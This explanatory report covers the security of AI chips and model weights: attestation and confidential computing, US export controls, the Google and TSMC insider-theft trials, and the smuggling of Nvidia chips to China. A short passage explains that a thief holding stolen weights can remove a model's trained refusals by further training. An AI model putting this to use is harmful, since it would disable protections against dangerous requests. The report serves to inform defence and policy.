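# Protecting AI chips and AI systems from theft and misuse

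## AI chips, model weights and how they are attacked

An AI chip is a processor built or adapted for training and running large AI models. The best known are Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units), which descend from chips for drawing video games. Drawing a game and running a neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, both require enormous numbers of small multiplications and additions. Most of these don't depend on each other's results, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes sooner than one that does them quickly in sequence. Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium are more specialised chips, designed almost entirely for machine learning.

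These chips and the models that run on them are now worth stealing. They also matter to governments, because the United States and China compete over AI and the chips limit how much of it a country can build and use. Protecting them involves ordinary computer security, chip design and trade law.

### Chips and weights

A phone can run a small AI system, such as the one that recognises its owner's face. A frontier model, meaning one at or near the limit of what AI can do, needs a data centre because training it takes so much computation. A US executive order of 2023 required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of that time, does at best about 10^15 operations a second in the number format usual for training, so one H100 would need about 3,000 years to do 10^26 operations. A hundred thousand of them would need twelve days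 at full speed, and about a month in practice, since chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from each other. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O’Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a frontier developer uses. According to the same paper, the computing power used in the largest training runs has more than quadrupled every year for a decade. Serving the finished model to millions of users also takes a large number of chips.

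The world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s by January 2026, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI in The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and the stock has grown since. Two companies supplied most of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026. Nvidia supplied 62.5% and Google 25.4%, by Epoch AI estimates in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. Neither company manufactures its own chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, makes most of Nvidia's processors. It also supplies Nvidia's rivals, including the big cloud companies that now design their own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). The Dutch company ASML is a leading supplier of the machines that chip factories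 use. SK Hynix of South Korea is Nvidia's main source of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and Broadcom, an American firm, works with Google to design the TPU, Google's AI chip.

This supply chain is narrow, which makes regulation practical. O'Gara and colleagues point out that high-end data-centre AI chips were less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at them affects almost no other chips. The narrowness also makes chip designs harder to keep secret, because the firms that design the chips have to share those designs with the firms that make them.

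Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Training starts from more or less random values and adjusts them until the model's outputs are good. The resulting list of numbers, with a modest amount of code to run it, is the model. A frontier developer spends hundreds of millions of dollars or more to produce this list, which is stored as a file. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the models in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), has about 229 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 229 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. The owner cannot simply lock the file away, because a chip needs the weights to answer a question. On an ordinary server, the weights sit unencrypted in memory for as long as the model is running.

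### What a thief can take

There are four things to take, and they leave the thief with very different amounts of work still to do.

A chip's design consists of documents and code. Someone who steals it saves years of engineering but still needs a factory that can make the chip, and very few exist. Finished chips can be used immediately, but they are useful only in large numbers. Onni Aarne, a consultant at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Federal News Network in 2024 that small numbers of chips would almost inevitably slip through, but that even a stolen container of them would not necessarily make much difference, because AI developers use tens of thousands. Aarne thinks the aim should be to prevent very large operations.

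By contrast, a thief needs only one copy of a model's weights, and the owner still has the original and may never notice the theft. The fourth target is a model's behaviour. The thief asks the model a great many questions and trains their own model on the answers, a technique known as distillation that requires no break-in. The resulting imitation has similar abilities but different weights.

Misuse takes two main forms. The first is running chips in ways that the law or the seller forbids. People may get the chips by diversion, where a legal buyer passes them on to someone barred from having them, or they may rent time on chips in another country. O'Gara and colleagues also mention customers who bought gaming GPUs in large numbers and connected them for AI training, against Nvidia's terms of service. The second form is running a stolen model with its safeguards removed. Developers train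 their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help with a biological weapon, and use filters to check what goes in and out. The filters are separate programs on the developer's servers, so a thief who steals the weights doesn't get them. The refusals are trained into the weights, but further training can undo them. The developer cannot see what the thief asks the model or cut off access by closing an account.

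### Who attacks, and from where

Attackers can be sorted by what they can reach. An outsider on the network can reach only what the target has connected to it, such as login pages, staff email and the interface customers use to query a model. To get in, this attacker needs a software flaw or somebody's password.

Another customer on the same chip starts with more access than an outsider. Cloud companies divide one machine, and sometimes one GPU, among several customers, and rely on a supervising program called a hypervisor to keep them apart. An attacker who is one of those customers can legitimately run programs there, and those programs share physical parts, such as memory, with the victim's. An employee has even more access, with a badge and a working password. To guard against employees, a company has to rely on narrow permissions, logs and colleagues who notice suspicious behaviour.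 The staff of a rented data centre belong in this group too, because whoever controls the hypervisor of an ordinary server can read the memory of everything that runs on it.

An attacker who owns the machine can tamper with its hardware, which defences against other attackers mostly assume works as designed. The owner can attach probes to the wires between processor and memory and record the data that passes. They can briefly disturb the supply voltage just as the chip is checking a password or signature, so that it skips the check. With better equipment, they can open the chip's package and examine the circuits. They can take as much time as they like and, if they have money, buy spare chips in case they damage some. They can also unplug the network cable, which stops the machine from sending alarms or receiving security updates.

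AI chips are hard to protect from physical attack because the owner may be the person the protection is meant to restrain. Bank cards pose a similar problem, but few people will spend millions to open one, whereas a government might well spend that on an AI chip. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examines the security features on today's chips and notes that the commercial versions generally do not aim to stop a well-resourced attacker who has physical possession of the chip. O'Gara and colleagues want protection that could withstand attackers up to the level of a state, and list it among the open problems. A more modest goal is a tamper-evident chip, on which physical interference leaves a trace. Unlike a tamper-proof chip, it does not defeat the interference, but the trace is enough where inspectors can visit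 from time to time. For model weights, the research organisation RAND similarly grades defences from SL1 to SL5 by the strongest attacker they can withstand.

### How a chip proves what it is running

Most technical protections for AI chips use the same few parts, all of which depend on digital signatures. A signature scheme uses a secret private key to produce signatures and a matching public key to check them. Anyone may have the public key, since it cannot be used to produce signatures.

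The root of trust is a small protected part of the chip that holds its secret keys and checks the software the chip starts with. It is called a "root" because no lower layer checks it. The chip's other security guarantees can be built on it, so they all fail if it is flawed or compromised. Large GPUs already contain a security processor that can serve as one.

Secure boot is the first of those guarantees. When the power comes on, the root of trust reads the first piece of software, checks the maker's signature on it, and runs it only if the signature is valid. Each piece then checks the next in the same way. If even one byte has been changed, the signature check fails and start-up halts. Similar checks keep unauthorised apps off iPhones. These checks establish that the software came from the right company, but not that it is free of bugs.

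A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area that protects a program while it runs. The machine's owner or operator is not meant to be able to read or change what is inside. The hardware encrypts the area's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has, and detects attempts to alter it. Running programs this way is called confidential computing. In the system that Asad and Grunseid tested, built from Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs, the protection also covers the links between processor and GPU and between GPUs, so a data centre can run a customer's model without being able to read its weights. They measured how much the protection slows the system and assumed that it is secure.

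A company about to send its weights to a rented machine in another country wants to know that the machine has a genuine chip running the right software, rather than a program imitating one. It can check this through attestation, in which the chip signs a statement that proves its identity and which software it is running.

1. The company's server, the verifier, picks a long random number and sends it to the chip.
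2. The chip collects its measurements. These are short fingerprints of the software it has loaded, which the root of trust recorded during start-up. Any change to the software gives a different fingerprint.
3. The chip signs the random number and the fingerprints together, using a private key built into it. That key is never supposed to leave the chip.
4. The chip sends back the signed report with a certificate, in which the maker vouches, under its own signature, that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip.
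5. The verifier checks the maker's signature on the certificate and then uses the public key in it to check the chip's signature on the report. It confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the fingerprints with a list of software it accepts.
6. If everything matches, the verifier releases whatever it was holding back, such as the key that decrypts the weights.

The random number prevents replays, in which an attacker records a valid report from an uncompromised machine and keeps resending it. An old report contains the wrong number, so it fails at step 5. A real server may need more than one report. The Intel and Nvidia system, for example, produces one for the protected area on the processor and another for the GPU.

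Attestation depends heavily on step 3. Someone who extracts the private key from a chip can sign any report they like, even for a machine with no protection, and the signature and certificate checks will still pass until the maker revokes that key. The attacker at the bench therefore matters even to customers whose own machines nobody has touched. An attestation report identifies the chip and its software, but on its own it doesn't show where the chip is.

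### US export controls

The US government's main tool is export controls, rules that require a licence to send certain goods abroad or forbid sending them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and decides on licence applications together with other agencies. It also keeps the Entity List of foreign companies and other parties that it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a licence to ship controlled goods to anyone on the list. Some companies have got round it by trading through affiliates with different names, as Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains. In 2025 BIS issued a rule to cover affiliates that listed parties own by half or more, but it has since suspended that rule.

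The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its first broad controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022, and revised them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). By then, Nvidia had designed products that fell just under the 2022 performance limits. The revision added a limit on performance density to stop buyers from assembling the same computing power from a larger number of smaller chips. It also extended the licence requirement to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, followed in January 2025, but BIS never enforced it.

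As of December 2026, exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 45 countries, whoever the buyer is, with some exceptions, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). They also need one, wherever the chips are going, if the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumes that it will deny licences for China. However, under a 15 January rule in the Federal Register (2026), it reviews case by case exports from the United States of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which is now two generations old. Among other conditions, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what US customers have received. The government approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips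 for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional figures in Head Topics' *Nvidia Reinstates Huang as CEO*. Nvidia has since stopped shipping under these licences and has not explained why, according to The Straits Times' November report *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Since 19 November 2026, the licence requirement has also covered chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule that made this change also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the repeal removed a separate export control on model weights. All of these controls bind the people in a sale, but the chip will work for anyone who plugs it in. In 2024, CNAS proposed closing this gap by building the licence into the hardware.

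## Theft of chip designs by insiders at Google and TSMC

Export controls on AI chips mostly govern who may buy them and do little to stop employees from copying documents that explain how a chip works or how to make it. In 2026, courts in San Francisco and Taiwan punished employees for copying such documents at Google and at the chip manufacturer TSMC.

### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer. He worked on the software that makes thousands of chips in a data centre run as a single supercomputer, and his job also gave him access to confidential documents about the hardware. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) lists seven categories of stolen trade secrets. Three concern the TPU, ranging from the chip's internal specifications to the software that shares out work among many TPUs. Two concern the machines and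 software Google built around GPUs bought from another company. The other two concern the SmartNIC, a network card with a Google-designed component that moves data quickly between servers.

Ding copied text and screenshots into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop. He converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal Google Drive account, starting with 129 files on 21 May 2022, according to The Wire China's account of the trial. By the following spring he had uploaded 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors argued that 105 of the documents were trade secrets.

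This method got past Google's monitoring. WebProtect, a program that flagged suspicious uploads, relied on information attached to a document, such as the author's Google identifier and the document's folder. Matt Linton of Google's security team testified that pasting the contents into a note left that information behind. Ding may not have chosen the method to evade the monitoring, since he had kept both work and private notes in the app from his first day.

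He was also looking for a job in China. In May 2022, the month of the first uploads, he had a video call with the head of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up. In June, Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By February 2023 the two men had a plan to buy a large number of AI chips, preferably Nvidia A100s or H100s, and build a supercomputer that could train a large language model. That April they pitched the plan to three prominent Chinese investment firms, none of which invested.

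Ding left Rongshu and founded his own company, Zhisuan. In November 2023 he presented it in Beijing at an investor event run by MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator. A document he sent to colleagues that month mentioned their experience with Google's platform and said "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". His list of prospective customers included state-owned companies, and he applied to a government-sponsored programme in Shanghai that recruits technical talent from abroad. He was still working for Google, which did not know about either start-up.

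Google missed a chance to catch Ding on 8 December 2023, when an investigator interviewed him by video. Security staff had noticed 66 files going to a personal account, some with information about employees, and worried that he was about to leave and take colleagues with him. Ding was in China, but an intern had been scanning his badge at his Google building at his request, including on that day, so badge records placed him there. He said he had no other job and signed a statement that he had deleted all confidential files, and the investigator closed the case.

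Three weeks later, somebody outside Google told the company about the Beijing presentation. Google cut off Ding's access, searched its logs and found the earlier uploads. FBI agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

### The convictions and the sentence

Prosecutors charged Ding with two offences. Theft of trade secrets, under section 1832 of the federal criminal code, means taking a secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, while knowing that this will injure the owner. The information must be valuable because it is secret, and the owner must have taken reasonable measures to protect it. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison per count. Economic espionage, under section 1831, carries up to 15 years. It requires the thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or a body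 or agent of one. When Ding tried to have the case dismissed, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts, one of economic espionage and one of trade secret theft for each category of documents. An FBI official quoted in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage. On 20 August, Judge Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts for lack of evidence, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

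Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of economic espionage because Ding copied the files between May 2022 and April 2023, and the evidence linking him to Chinese state bodies came later, from September to December 2023. By then he had formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", Chhabria wrote in the order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had also downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023, but the judge answered that they had never told the jury this download was a theft.

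The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (Atkins, 2026) reports that prosecutors had asked for nearly six years. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. The standard range was zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. It was probably low because federal guidelines set the range for theft largely by financial loss, and prosecutors had no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone. Chhabria went above the range, calling the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" and saying that a sentence without prison would not be serious enough or deter Ding and others, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Less than two weeks earlier, in the acquittal order, he had described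 the same theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

Ding is appealing his conviction, and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that the State Department has imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. The department used a 2023 law against foreigners who knowingly commit or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The government had first used that law in February 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About… The First Use of Economic Sanctions*. The sanctions will probably have little practical effect on Zhisuan, which Ding's lawyers had already told the court was defunct,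 but MiraclePlus has more to lose. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, although the indictment describes a signed agreement that gave one of its affiliates 7% of Zhisuan.

### The TSMC case

Chen Li-ming was an engineer at TSMC before he joined the marketing department of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, the local unit of Japan's largest maker of chip-manufacturing equipment. His new employer wanted to sell etching machines to TSMC for its 2-nanometre process. These machines remove material from a silicon wafer to form the circuit pattern. "2-nanometre" refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean more advanced technology.

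Between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, Chen repeatedly asked two former colleagues still at TSMC, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, for confidential information. Prosecutors said he photographed and copied what they provided so that Tokyo Electron could evaluate and improve its etching machines, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026). TSMC noticed irregularities, investigated them internally and reported the case to the authorities on 8 July 2025. Investigators later found more TSMC secrets in Tokyo Electron Taiwan's cloud storage. Prosecutors then brought further charges against Chen and charged another TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, and a Tokyo Electron employee, Lu Yi-yin.

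Prosecutors brought the charges under Taiwan's National Security Act, which protects "national core key technologies". These include techniques for making chips at 14 nanometres and below, along with the key gases, chemicals and equipment. Prosecutors accused Chen and his two sources of taking such secrets for use outside Taiwan. They also indicted Tokyo Electron Taiwan for failing to supervise Chen, the first time a company had faced charges under this part of the act.

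On 27 April 2026 the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years in prison, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. Lu received a suspended sentence of ten months. The court fined Tokyo Electron Taiwan NT$150 million (about $4.8 million) but suspended the fine for three years, on condition that the company pay NT$100 million to TSMC and the rest to the treasury. *台積電洩密案 東京威力公司不上訴確定*, in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, reports that the company had admitted the offence, cooperated with investigators and settled with TSMC, and that it did not appeal. Its Japanese parent stressed that neither the court nor its own inquiry had found the organisation to be involved, according to WOKV's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years*. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026) reports that Taiwan's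 Supreme Court rejected appeals by two of the former TSMC employees on 30 July, making their sentences final.

### Why the penalties differ

Ding and Chen Li-ming both stole to advance their careers. The Taiwanese judge said Chen mainly wanted to "improve his personal work performance". Chhabria found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Neither court found that a government had directed the theft, yet Chen's sentence is ten times as long as Ding's.

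The laws explain much of the gap. In the United States, the more serious offence depends on whom the thief meant to benefit, which is hard to prove when the thief is still looking for customers. In Taiwan, Chen's offence depended on which technology he took and whether it was for use abroad. Prosecutors could secure a ten-year sentence without linking him to any government, and the beneficiary was a TSMC supplier from a friendly country. Harm was also easier to show in Chen's case. According to the Taipei Times, the indictment alleged that Tokyo Electron had used the material to improve its machines and win a place in the 2-nanometre process. Ding's lawyers, by contrast, could tell the jury that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files.

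### What stolen documents are worth

A central dispute at Ding's trial was how much the Google files could have helped him. Prosecution experts testified that the documents would let him "skip huge parts of the design process" for an AI supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Steve Novak, a defence expert, told the jury he found it "very implausible" that anyone could replicate the system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents.

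Both could be right, because a stolen design can save time without providing a working system. The TPU specifications were of little use to Ding himself, because he had no factory to make the chip and planned to use Nvidia's chips. The documents about connecting and managing thousands of GPUs fitted that plan better. But the United States had already restricted exports of the A100 and H100 to China, so he would have had to find smuggled or stockpiled chips. He would also have had to adapt software written for Google's own machines. A Chinese employer had turned him down partly because it thought Google's systems were so self-contained that the company's engineers might struggle elsewhere.

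The investors' reaction is also evidence that Ding could do little with the files. Sinovation Ventures, one of the firms that declined in April 2023, said the pitch left out too many technical points for it to judge whether the idea was feasible. By then, Ding had copied nearly everything he would take. Prosecutors argued that he uploaded more documents when investors asked for detail, but the extra documents did not persuade any of them. Zhisuan had two full-time employees and one part-time employee when he launched it.

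Stolen designs are most dangerous in the hands of an established company that lacks only a few specific details. Tokyo Electron was much better placed than Zhisuan to use what it received, because it already built etching machines and had engineers who could interpret TSMC's data. It lacked only information about how its customer's process worked, so photographs of the right pages could be more useful to it than 14,000 pages were to Zhisuan.

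### Which safeguards worked

The usual measures against insiders start with letting employees open only the files their jobs require. According to the indictment, Google restricted the stolen secrets to employees whose work involved them. The defence said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the 105 documents, and that some carried no confidentiality notice. Loose access is also a legal risk, because trade-secret law requires companies to take reasonable measures to protect their secrets. The defence argued that Google had not done so, but the jury disagreed. Even strict limits would have let Ding read what he needed for his job, and Chen got round the loss of his own access by asking people who still had theirs.

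Google also kept detailed logs, but they were more useful as evidence than as a warning. Its systems recorded about 3 trillion data points of employee activity a day, including six million uploads and downloads, so staff depended on software to pick out suspicious activity. When the software flagged Ding in December 2023, the investigator accepted his explanation. A search of his older uploads would have exposed him then, as it did three weeks later.

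Checks on Ding's location also failed. Google's system should alert security staff when an employee's badge and login appear in different places, but nobody caught the mismatch while the intern was scanning Ding's badge. The indictment also describes automatic limits on network access for employees travelling to China, but Ding uploaded files from there on 2 December.

TSMC did better in that it discovered the theft itself, but this took at least 18 months, about as long as Google took to find out about Ding. TSMC has since promised to strengthen its internal controls, according to Taipei Times' *Offenders sentenced up to 10 years for spying on TSMC* (2026).

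Limits on personal accounts and devices might have helped more. If Google had blocked all uploads from work laptops to personal cloud accounts, Ding could not have uploaded his PDFs that way, even though WebProtect could not recognise their contents. He could still have photographed his screen, as Chen photographed TSMC's material. Taking a photograph sends nothing over the company's network, so upload filters cannot detect it. A company can ban phones where staff view its most sensitive files, or look for people who open files they don't need. Photography threatens designs because a few pages can be valuable, whereas an insider who wanted a model's weights would have to copy hundreds of gigabytes.

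## Smuggling of Nvidia chips to China

Buyers in China have obtained large numbers of restricted Nvidia chips, although Linwei Ding never got the Nvidia chips he wanted for his supercomputer. Most of the restricted chips that reach China are diverted through buyers in other countries.

### How diversion works

The most detailed public account of a diversion scheme comes from an indictment that federal prosecutors in New York unsealed on 19 March 2026. It concerns Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds servers containing Nvidia's chips for data centres. Prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged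 sequence as follows.

1. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order the servers as if for its own use.
2. The defendants and the Company-1 executives forged documents that named Company-1 as the end user, so that Super Micro would approve the orders.
3. Super Micro shipped the servers openly. It often assembled them in the United States, sent them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them from there to Company-1.
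4. A logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.
5. The conspirators filled Company-1's rented warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, replicas that did not work, for inspectors to look at.

The dummies were on display for an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, and some again for a US Commerce Department inspection that December. Before the second visit, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attaching them to the dummies and their boxes. Dummies can fool an inspector who checks serial numbers against a list but doesn't switch the machines on.

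Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious, and as Company-1's orders grew, they put shipments on hold and began audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted and that Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor, according to NonproArchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

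Smugglers also have to get the goods past customs. In May 2025, a Shanghai company received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia that the customs paperwork described as "storage chassis", the frames that hold the parts of a storage server. Bloomberg reporters point out in The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* that the price of $264,108 per unit is far too high for a chassis but normal for a server with Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. Smuggled goods often pass through several countries and front companies, according to a source in The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia’s gear*.

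C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that studies illicit networks, traced 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million in total through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought restricted chips from uncredentialed companies as part of much larger contracts.

Once the chips are in China, they are sold fairly openly, because this breaks no Chinese law. In 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces. Buyers may pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and this markup leaves plenty of money for brokers, warehouses and dummy servers.

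### What the Super Micro case has established

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that "most" of what it ordered for the defendants went to China, but they have put a dollar figure only on the servers that arrived between late April and mid-May 2025, which were worth at least $510 million. Headlines usually give the full $2.5 billion as the amount smuggled.

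Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Of the other two people charged, Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's (2026) *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Super Micro is not a defendant. It has cut ties with all three, and its chief executive has argued that they deceived the company too.

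### Megaspeed

US authorities have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, since 2024 but have not announced any charges. Alice Huang founded the company in 2023, and its original parent was a Chinese gaming company. Nvidia officially approved Megaspeed within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

Megaspeed is under suspicion partly because it imported more Nvidia GPUs than Nvidia has found at its sites. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 between its founding and November 2025, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI quotes, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other roughly 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage, in transit or somewhere Nvidia had not looked.

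Megaspeed's internal records do not settle whether its Nvidia hardware reached China. *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts* (Head Topics) describes a review by Reuters reporters of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, covering $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware. The reporters found nothing in them to show that hardware had reached China. Among the largest entries are a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion and an order for $1.52 billion, both involving Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports another large entry, an $804 million order from a supplier linked to the Chinese server maker Inspur. The Apex deals were for the use of chips in data centres outside China, which US rules largely allowed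 at the time.

Restricted hardware has turned up in Shanghai, at a data centre with ties to Alice Huang. In November 2026, Shanghai Shuoyao offered a rack of Nvidia equipment as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, and the lender's filing gave the serial number. Bloomberg reporters looked up the number in a public warranty database and found that it belonged to a GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the one after Hopper. Exporters have always needed a licence to send Blackwell chips to China. A second company at the site had described a Blackwell server in its loan documents a year earlier.

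The link from that rack to Megaspeed is indirect. Shuoyao confirmed that it is one of Megaspeed's service providers but called the relationship "ordinary commercial cooperation". In 2024, Megaspeed showed investors a rendering of the Shanghai project to illustrate its own largest data centre. The reporters have no evidence that Megaspeed sent any hardware there. Megaspeed denies smuggling and says it complies with US export controls. It has also hired outside lawyers to run an internal investigation, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

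The US government moved slowly. According to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026), Commerce investigators opened their inquiry in 2024 and in May 2025 asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list the following month. Little more happened in public until November 2026.

On 23 November, BIS added Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies to the Entity List. A listing means BIS has judged that a company poses a significant risk of diversion, and it does not require BIS to prove in court that any took place. Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex and says it never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, asked why the Commerce Department had taken so long, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

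Experts also disagree about whether the listing will have any effect. An ordinary listing does not cover most goods made outside the United States, such as the processors that TSMC makes for Nvidia. BIS has extended the restrictions to foreign-made goods for some Chinese companies through a special designation, Footnote 4, but did not apply it to Megaspeed. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, therefore expects the listing to do essentially nothing to keep Nvidia's AI processors from Megaspeed. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* argues more convincingly that a separate US rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they come from, so Megaspeed needs a licence for them anyway, which BIS will presumably refuse now that the company is listed. The gap remains for less powerful chips, which that rule does not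 cover.

### What Jensen Huang told Congress

Jensen Huang denied for years that smuggling was a problem. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* quotes him telling reporters in Taipei on 17 May 2025 that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion". According to prosecutors, at least $510 million worth of Super Micro servers had gone to China in the few weeks before he spoke. He also claimed that Nvidia's latest systems were too big to smuggle, but a GB300 rack, which can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, reached Shanghai.

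On 1 December 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang answered questions under oath for nearly 12 hours in a private session before the leaders of two House committees. Several lawmakers said he had admitted for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips into China, according to The Irish Times' *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026). But Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had acknowledged that some American AI chips were diverted without specifically saying they were Nvidia's, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026).

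Two days later, Huang told a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it," as quoted in Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*. He blamed "our customer's customer's customer", far down the supply chain, and maintained that Megaspeed had not diverted chips.

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's defence of the company is narrower than his earlier denials. He told senators that he believes Nvidia has not sold restricted chips to any customer it *believed* was diverting them to China, according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026). That could be true even if many of its chips ended up there. Dan Traficonte, who studies US-Chinese technology competition at Northeastern University, told CBS News that Nvidia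 might have done everything it could and still missed a sufficiently sophisticated customer.

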